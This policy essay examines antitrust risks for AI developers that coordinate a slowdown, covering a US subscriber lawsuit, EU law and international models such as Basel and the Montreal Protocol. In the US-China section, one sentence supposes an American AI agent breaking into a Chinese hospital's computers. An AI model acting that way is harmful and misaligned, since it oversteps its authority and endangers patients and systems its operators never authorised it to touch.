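On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the four argue the companies agreed to slow development, mostly on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

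The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among powerful companies control its safety. He does not deny that AI needs rules, but he objects to companies setting them through such agreements.

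The plaintiffs will find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. Praising a rival's essay is not the same as promising to follow it, and the executives set no common limit or date in public. But Lehane's remark shows that three of the companies were also talking privately, and if the case proceeds, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand records of those talks.

Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because American law triples the damages that a successful antitrust plaintiff receives. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and an agreed slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them for a year. They lose $120 million. If they sued and won, the companies would owe $360 million, which is 360 times California's maximum fine for one violation of its frontier safety law. A developer might risk more money by agreeing with its rivals to slow down than by violating that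 law.

### Letters, guidance and a narrow statute

Companies can reduce this risk without a full exemption. A developer can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. SAFA's founders could ask about their testing rules before SAFA opens, and a favorable letter would reassure smaller companies thinking of joining.

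Agencies can also publish general guidance. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department announced that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law, and the department has been considering an update for AI. Mondaq points out that this approach suits warnings about jailbreaks better than discussions of release dates or the pace of development.

Broader guidelines used to give most collaborations a safe harbor if the participants' combined market share was 20% or less. The Biden administration withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, and the agencies asked for advice on new ones in February 2026. They had not issued replacements by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

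The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbor specifically for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. a16z (2026), a venture capital firm, wanted one for AI testing and open standards, but thought sharing plans for output and innovation should remain "highly suspect". ICLE, a research center on law and economics, recommended restoring the 20% limit and allowing 25% for joint research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably exceed both limits, so a safe harbor based on market share would help smaller companies more than SAFA's founders.

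Guidance may persuade a judge, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. States can sue too. California's new law against monopolization takes effect next year, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

Only a statute can protect companies from all of these plaintiffs. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits plaintiffs to their actual losses if the partners notify the government. Congress extended the Act to standards organizations in 2004 but left out their member companies, so SAFA's members could face triple damages even if SAFA did not. Congress could close that gap for safety testing without permitting a joint slowdown.

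*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically mixed panel of antitrust specialists about an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption from Congress but thought guidance would be useful.

Their reasons differed. One said industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another expected a law to go out of date and thought guidance would be easier to withdraw. A third wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because developers had shown they would not put safety first. At least one would consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

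One specialist objects that agencies have no expertise in weighing less competition against a lower risk of disaster, and that the engineers' case may forbid them to try. This is especially awkward for safety advocates because, if the case does forbid it, guidance can't make a joint slowdown lawful, though it can still reduce the legal risk of shared testing.

### The exclusion argument

A safety agreement can also hurt companies that never joined it. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the American labs of forming a cartel and wrote that the rules for AI "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had similar worries about the White House's planned regulator.

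Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes the economic argument that a company that adopts a costly precaution is at a disadvantage until the government imposes the same cost on its rivals. Anthropic's permanent evaluators fit this pattern, because the company wants governments to require them everywhere. Economists call an alliance between moral campaigners and businesses that profit from the same rule "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that favored bans on selling alcohol. Il Foglio argues that Amodei is both the moral campaigner and the businessman who profits.

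Outside evaluation could be expensive, especially relative to a small developer's revenue. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That would be 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year and 40% for one earning $500 million. A smaller company would need a smaller contract, but some of the work costs about the same for a developer of any size.

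A safety program can also give its members a commercial advantage. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the Mythos model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. According to aicentral, members get exclusive access to the model's preview version. Limiting access makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, but a security company outside the program has to compete without the model.

A standard would also exclude open-weight models, even without mentioning them, if it required developers to monitor every user or withdraw a dangerous model, because developers of open-weight models can do neither. Excluding these models may sometimes be the right decision for safety. But closed-model companies should not make that decision, because they compete with free models and so have a financial interest in excluding them.

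Supporters of common rules reply that revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small companies, as in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework. They add that board seats could be reserved for open-source developers, as in Hassabis's plan. ICLE favors lenient treatment for joint safety standards only if the standards remain open and nondiscriminatory.

Thresholds protect most startups, but they don't address the case of Meta, which is far too large to be exempt. They also do little for a newcomer that crosses the threshold just as it begins to threaten the leaders. A few reserved seats help less than they seem to if the large closed-model companies can always outvote whoever holds them. Letting a public agency set the threshold, as Thomas proposes, would be a stronger protection.

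A slowdown could help or hurt the leading AI companies, depending on its design. If only the most capable models had to wait, Meta and other companies behind the leaders could catch up. If nobody could pass a fixed capability limit, a newcomer could match the established companies' models but never surpass them, and those companies would keep their advantages in customers and computing power. A limit that rose as safety techniques improved would harm competition less, provided that the companies already at the limit didn't decide when to raise it.

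### When a law orders or supervises the coordination

A statute removes much of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every developer to wait 60 days before using a new model to improve the next one, each company would wait to comply with the law, and there would be no private agreement to challenge. The companies could also lobby for such a law together, because joint appeals to government generally don't violate antitrust law.

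Government supervision can also protect a private body from antitrust claims, as two cases about the New York Stock Exchange show. In the first, the exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and in 1963 the Supreme Court let the broker sue. In the second, investors challenged the fixed commissions that the exchange's members charged. This was price fixing, but the SEC had the power to review the rates and had used it, so in 1975 the Court held that the exchange was immune.

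State governments can give similar protection, but they have to supervise the work. North Carolina let practicing dentists run its dental board, which told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015, the Supreme Court denied the board immunity because no state official had actively supervised the decision. California would face the same problem if it let developers write binding safety rules without supervising their work.

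The Defense Production Act already gives the federal government a way to supervise agreements among rivals. Companies that carry out an approved voluntary agreement under the Act gain a defense against antitrust suits, but the attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Thomas suggests using the Act to start an AI standards body. An agreement on defending against AI cyberattacks would fit the Act's purpose fairly well, but an open-ended limit on AI progress would be harder to justify as national defense.

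SAFA has no such protection. It can write tests, collect incident reports and certify auditors at relatively low legal risk if it treats outsiders fairly. Its members would take a much larger risk if they agreed to delay any model that failed a test, even though that power would do the most for safety. Any private body without government backing faces the same trade-off between power and legal risk.

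### How European law differs

The European Union's main rule on agreements between companies, Article 101 of its founding treaty, lists limits on "technical development" among the things it prohibits. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. The carmakers cooperated to do less for public health, whereas AI developers would be trying to reduce a danger. But the case established that rivals can break EU law by agreeing to hold back a technology, even if they don't discuss prices.

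The Commission also doesn't have to prove a formal agreement. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), officials consider coordinated behavior or an exchange of information enough. The officials were discussing pricing software, but the same principle could apply to developers that tell one another when they plan to train their next models.

Article 101 has a written exception that American law lacks. Companies may restrict competition if the restriction improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A shared safety test could meet those conditions fairly easily. Developers that slowed down together would have to show that the delay produced benefits they could not have achieved separately.

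The maximum EU antitrust fine is 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, more than three times the AI Act's maximum for breaking the rules on frontier models. An American waiver would not protect companies from this fine, so developers with European customers would also have to satisfy the European Commission before slowing development together.

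## Whether international agreements work without national law

The European Commission can fine a company directly because the European Union's member states gave it that power by treaty, and their courts enforce its decisions. No worldwide organization has such power over AI developers, so national governments would have to apply a global agreement to them.

### How an international rule reaches a company

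If governments agreed that every frontier developer must show inspectors its internal test results before releasing a model, several people would still have to act before the rule affected a company in San Francisco.

| Step | Who acts | Who can compel them |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the agreement | Each government | Nobody |
| Approving it at home | For a US treaty, two-thirds of the Senate | Nobody |
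| Writing it into domestic law | Usually the legislature | Almost nobody |
| Applying it to the company | A national regulator | Domestic courts |
| Responding if a country does none of this | Other governments, through complaints or trade penalties | Nobody |

A treaty places a legal duty on the countries that join it, not on their companies. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires the parties to a treaty to perform it in good faith. Nobody can force a company to comply until a regulator has a domestic law to enforce.

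A treaty can bind a country internationally without being enforceable in its courts. In 2004, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In 2008, the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that neither the treaties nor the president's instruction bound Texas without an act of Congress, and Texas executed José Medellín that August. Some treaties take effect in American courts automatically, but one that required inspections and fines probably would not. An AI developer could argue, as Texas did, that an international agreement did not bind it because Congress had not put the agreement into law.

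### Civil aviation and the Basel bank rules

Airlines follow international safety standards because national authorities require them to. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created under a 1944 treaty, writes standards for aircraft, pilots and airports, and each country's aviation authority puts them into its own rules. ICAO can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline. A country that won't follow a standard can notify ICAO of the difference.

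When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China's regulator grounded the model the next day, European regulators followed a day later, and the United States a day after that. Regulators abroad had largely relied on the American certificate, so one country's mistake had put the aircraft into service around the world. An AI agreement in which countries accepted one another's safety tests would save a lot of work but carry the same risk.

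Countries with poor aviation oversight can lose business abroad. The US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the agency restored the rating in September 2023. Mexico's strong incentive to meet ICAO's standards came from American officials, who controlled access to the American market.

Bank regulators cooperate without a treaty. Central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions agree through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision on how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. Under the first agreement, in 1988, a bank that lent a company $100 million needed $8 million of capital. The committee's decisions have no legal force, so its members put them into effect at home, where they can already restrict a bank's business or take away its license.

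The 1988 agreement owed much to a deal that American and British regulators had made the year before. Banks everywhere wanted to do business in New York and London, so other countries had good reason to accept similar rules. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests the two most important countries can start with an agreement between themselves.

Each country can weaken the Basel banking rules at home. In 2019, American regulators exempted most banks with less than $250 billion in assets from a rule requiring them to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. Silicon Valley Bank, which benefited from the exemption, failed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The Basel Committee could not have stopped the exemption, which may not have broken any commitment because the Basel standards are meant for internationally active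 banks.

The international network of AI testing institutes resembles the Basel Committee, except that its members have much less power at home. A bank that refused to show British regulators its books could lose its license, whereas a developer can turn down the British institute's tests without penalty.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade measures

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of an agreement that put effective pressure on countries outside it. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the protocol in 1987 and every UN member eventually ratified it.

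Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs, and many products containing them, with countries that stayed out. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that this kept manufacturers from moving to a non-member country while still selling to members. It also helped that companies had reasonable substitutes for CFCs and that most governments expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Some influential countries would have gained even by acting alone. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, also credit its fair treatment of different countries. Poorer members had extra time to comply, and a fund paid much of their cost.

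The members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Customs officers can test the gas in a refrigerator, but they can't tell whether a circuit board was cleaned with CFCs. A trade ban on goods designed with AI would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

Scientists could also detect cheating from abroad. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Even with this evidence, emissions fell only after Chinese officials enforced the rules against the factories. AI training runs can't be detected with the same kind of monitoring, because they can't be found by sampling the air.

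### Why internet standards need so little law

The internet comes closest to international governance without state regulation. Volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) write many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data. ICANN, a California nonprofit, coordinates domain names so that the same address leads to the same website everywhere. The US government stopped formally supervising that work in 2016. ICANN relies on contracts that courts can enforce, but no law makes phone manufacturers use the IETF's standards. Manufacturers use them because a phone without them couldn't load a web page.

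Everyone gains from compatibility, and a company that ignores a compatibility standard mostly hurts itself. Internet standards work much less well when following them mainly helps other people. In 2000, the IETF recommended that network operators block outgoing data with a forged return address, because attackers use such data to flood websites with traffic. An operator has to pay to install this filter, which mainly protects people outside its network. More than 25 years later, many networks still don't use one.

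A common format for incident reports would save every developer effort, so companies could adopt it without a law. Developers have less incentive to spend another month testing a model, or to decide not to build it, because they would pay most of the cost while the people who might have been harmed would get most of the benefit.

Voluntary technical standards may also arrive too late for the newest models. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 standards experts, using work on bias in language models as an example. The experts praised the international standards organizations' reputation and broad membership but saw problems with the speed of AI development and with issues that depend on people's values. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these organizations should handle well-established issues and leave newer technical ones to specialized partners.

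### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

Economists have tried to work out how many countries will join an agreement when nobody can force them to. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) assumes that all states are alike, that a state joins only if it gains by doing so, and that the members then do whatever is best for them as a group.

In the simplest version, a state that restrains itself pays a cost c, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. Because b is smaller than c, no state gains by acting alone. If k states join and all restrain themselves, each member's net gain is

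k × b − c

The members will restrain themselves only if this isn't negative. Suppose c is 10 and b is 3.

| Members | Do they restrain themselves? | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No, since 3 × 3 − 10 = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | Yes | 5 | 15 |

With four members, no state gains by joining or leaving. If a member left, the other three would abandon the agreement, and the departing member's gain would fall from 2 to 0. An outsider already receives 12 and would get only 5 as the fifth member. An agreement among five would not last, because a member that left would gain 12 instead of 5 while the other four continued to cooperate. In general, the stable agreement has the smallest whole number of members k for which kb is at least c. Here that number is four, whether the world has 20 states or 200.

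With 20 states, an agreement among four of them produces a total gain of 200 for members and outsiders, far less than the 1,000 they would gain if all 20 restrained themselves.

The model allows much larger agreements, but only when states gain little from them. In a world of 200 states, an agreement would need all of them only if b were about 0.05. Each state would then pay 10 for a net gain of at most about 0.05. Barrett concludes that self-enforcing agreements can sustain worldwide cooperation only when the total gains from it are small.

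He also finds that making states keep their agreements doesn't help very much, because just as few would sign even if every state always obeyed the agreements it signed. Inspectors can catch a member that cheats but have no authority over a country that never joined.

Trade penalties can change the result. Suppose the members impose a penalty t on every outsider. Once four states have joined, another state that joins pays c, gains an extra b and avoids t, so it should join if

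t > c − b

In the example, any penalty above 7 would make everyone join. Barrett points out that the Montreal Protocol had such a mechanism and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, did not. Members also have to be willing to impose the penalty, which will usually reduce their own trade. Some proposals for certifying countries' AI rules try to guarantee this willingness by requiring members to write the trade restrictions into their own laws first.

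### When only a few countries have developers

Barrett acknowledges that real countries are not alike, and in AI they differ greatly. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. In Barrett's model, any four states can form a useful agreement, but four countries without a frontier developer could sign one without affecting any frontier model.

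Research on agreements among unequal countries has produced mixed results. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which deals with debris in space, cites earlier work in which differences in costs and benefits made larger and more valuable agreements possible. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) cites a less encouraging finding that large agreements were stable only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good. The Call for Control, which neither the United States nor China signed, looks like an agreement of this latter kind.

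A version with only two states, both home to frontier developers, is more realistic. Keep c at 10.

- If b is below 5, the two states lose even by restraining themselves together.
- If b is between 5 and 10, they gain by acting together but not alone, so they need an agreement.
- If b is above 10, each should restrain itself whatever the other does.

At b = 6, each state gains 2 from an agreement. If one secretly cheated, it would gain 6 and the other would lose 4, so verification matters a great deal between two rivals. Barrett's result about keeping promises depends on members noticing when another stops cooperating, and an American official can't easily see what a Chinese developer is training.

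President Trump and Finland's President Stubb in effect disagree about b and c. Trump believes the AI race has a winner, which implies that c is large for the leading country. Stubb believes everyone would lose, which implies that b is so large that the United States might gain by slowing down even if no other country did.

Governments' preferences may also be less selfish than the model assumes. *Earth stewardship* describes a case where each country prefers to do its part as long as most others do theirs. Cooperation would then be more like adopting an internet standard, and countries would mainly need evidence that the others were cooperating. The leading developers made a similar offer in June, saying they would support a pause if their competitors stopped too. Trump's statements give little sign that he shares this preference.

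The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. But private companies train frontier AI, so a government can't restrain it without some legal power over them. Even a perfectly self-enforcing agreement among states would therefore depend on national law.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's announcement still called it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He estimated the American lead at a year or more and said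 he didn't want to open up American technology to China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat broader aims before the next meeting. He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries share good ways to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In 2024, President Biden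 and Xi had agreed in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more decisions but is much less definite.

An agreement about armies can work without new laws because each government commands its own soldiers. The incident channel depends more on national law, because officials can warn the other country only about incidents they know of, and no US federal statute requires frontier developers to report them. If another American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government might learn of it from the Chinese government.

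An international limit on AI training would require much more than a hotline between governments. China could probably impose such a limit on its companies sooner than the United States could. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required many companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public. These rules are mainly about content, but they give officials an established way to control releases. American officials used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June, but Congress has passed no law designed to limit how developers train models in the United States.

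Relations have since worsened. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that AI safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Chinese officials see American officials fighting one another and don't know whom to approach. Martin reports in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* that at the end of November, US agencies warned American companies about doing business in China, days after the administration announced new 20% tariffs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

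Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", but CNA reports that he also told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules and would work on them together. The two statements are compatible if each country writes its own rules, as bank regulators do under the Basel agreements.

### China's organization and the American alternative

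China is also organizing countries without the United States. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair and to promote its "healthy and orderly development". The report mentions no inspections, binding limits or penalties.

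WAICO attracted 29 countries quickly, as Barrett's model would predict for an agreement that requires little of its members. Most of them have no frontier developers to restrain, and they gain a voice and perhaps access to technology. Barrett discusses a similar argument by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that governments mostly comply with international agreements because they avoid ones that would be hard to keep. WAICO could still become useful if it persuaded China to accept limits on its own developers, because limits in the other founding countries would change very little.

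The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories by the end of June, including Germany and the Netherlands. At the group's June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favoring AI growth. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica and signed the Call for Control, so a country can evidently belong to more than one group.

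Pax Silica includes many of the countries that could impose trade measures on AI chips like those in the Montreal Protocol, but they joined to secure their supplies, not to enforce safety standards. To get a safety agreement, the United States could offer reliable access to chips to countries that adopt good national rules, but the Trump administration has shown no interest in doing so.

### Open-weight models

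Even an agreement between the United States and China might not last if a developer elsewhere could release the weights of an equally capable model. No government could then recall the copies people had downloaded.

One release can therefore undo other countries' restraint. If two countries prevent their companies from offering a model that can attack power grids and a developer in a third publishes one, attackers have what they need. CFCs were different, because every ton a country didn't emit helped the ozone layer, whatever other countries did. In the two-state example, such a release elsewhere might reduce the benefit of each country's restraint from 6 to 2. Restraint would then leave each country 6 worse off (2 × 2 − 10 = −6), and both would have good reason to abandon it.

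The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and China presents openness as a benefit to poorer countries. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". A strict limit on open releases would require him to withdraw something he has offered to countries whose support he wants. Any agreement would probably have to give those countries another way to use capable models, perhaps through a service that a trusted operator monitors.

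Governments have struggled to control downloadable software through national law. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad despite US export controls. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. A frontier model is much harder to produce than an encryption program, so governments have more opportunity to act before its release. They could require a developer to test a model with its safeguards removed, since users will be able to remove them, and prohibit publication if the model is too dangerous in that state. Every country capable of producing such a model would need a similar law.

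An agreement that omitted open-weight models could still gain some time. Developers that learn from the outputs of closed models would have less to copy if the leading companies slowed down, so their progress might slow too. But those with enough chips and skilled researchers could continue without copying them, so this would be an unreliable basis for a long pause.

### How national laws leak across borders

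Supporters of an international agreement can argue the opposite, that national law doesn't work without international cooperation. For example, American controls limited which AI chips Chinese companies could buy, so some of those companies rented computing power from data centers in other countries. In November, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China threatened countermeasures.

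The new rule may close one gap, but American inspectors have no general right to enter a data center in Malaysia and check who is using it. Malaysian officials could do that under their own law. An agreement with their government might therefore achieve more than another American restriction, especially if it gave Malaysia dependable access to chips in return.

Developers could likewise avoid safety rules by moving their training to a country without them. Moving would be difficult for a company that depends on thousands of specialists and several enormous data centers, but a developer might well prefer a country with fewer rules for its next data center. Governments can partly prevent this by regulating access to their markets. The EU's AI Act applies to an American developer that sells its models in Europe, wherever it trained them, but it gives the EU no control over a developer that doesn't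 want European customers.

Leaks are a good reason for countries to coordinate their laws, but each country would still need its own law to carry out its part of an agreement. The United States and China could start with matching laws instead of a treaty. Each might require its developers to report dangerous incidents and to stop at the same capability threshold until they had met certain safety conditions. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* studies promises of this kind, in which one country does more if another does, and finds that they are "cheap talk" if both sides can take them back. A president can abandon an understanding that exists only in a television interview. If Congress passed limits that took effect once China had adopted similar ones and allowed inspectors to check them, a president could not repeal them alone, and China would have a stronger reason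 to believe the offer.
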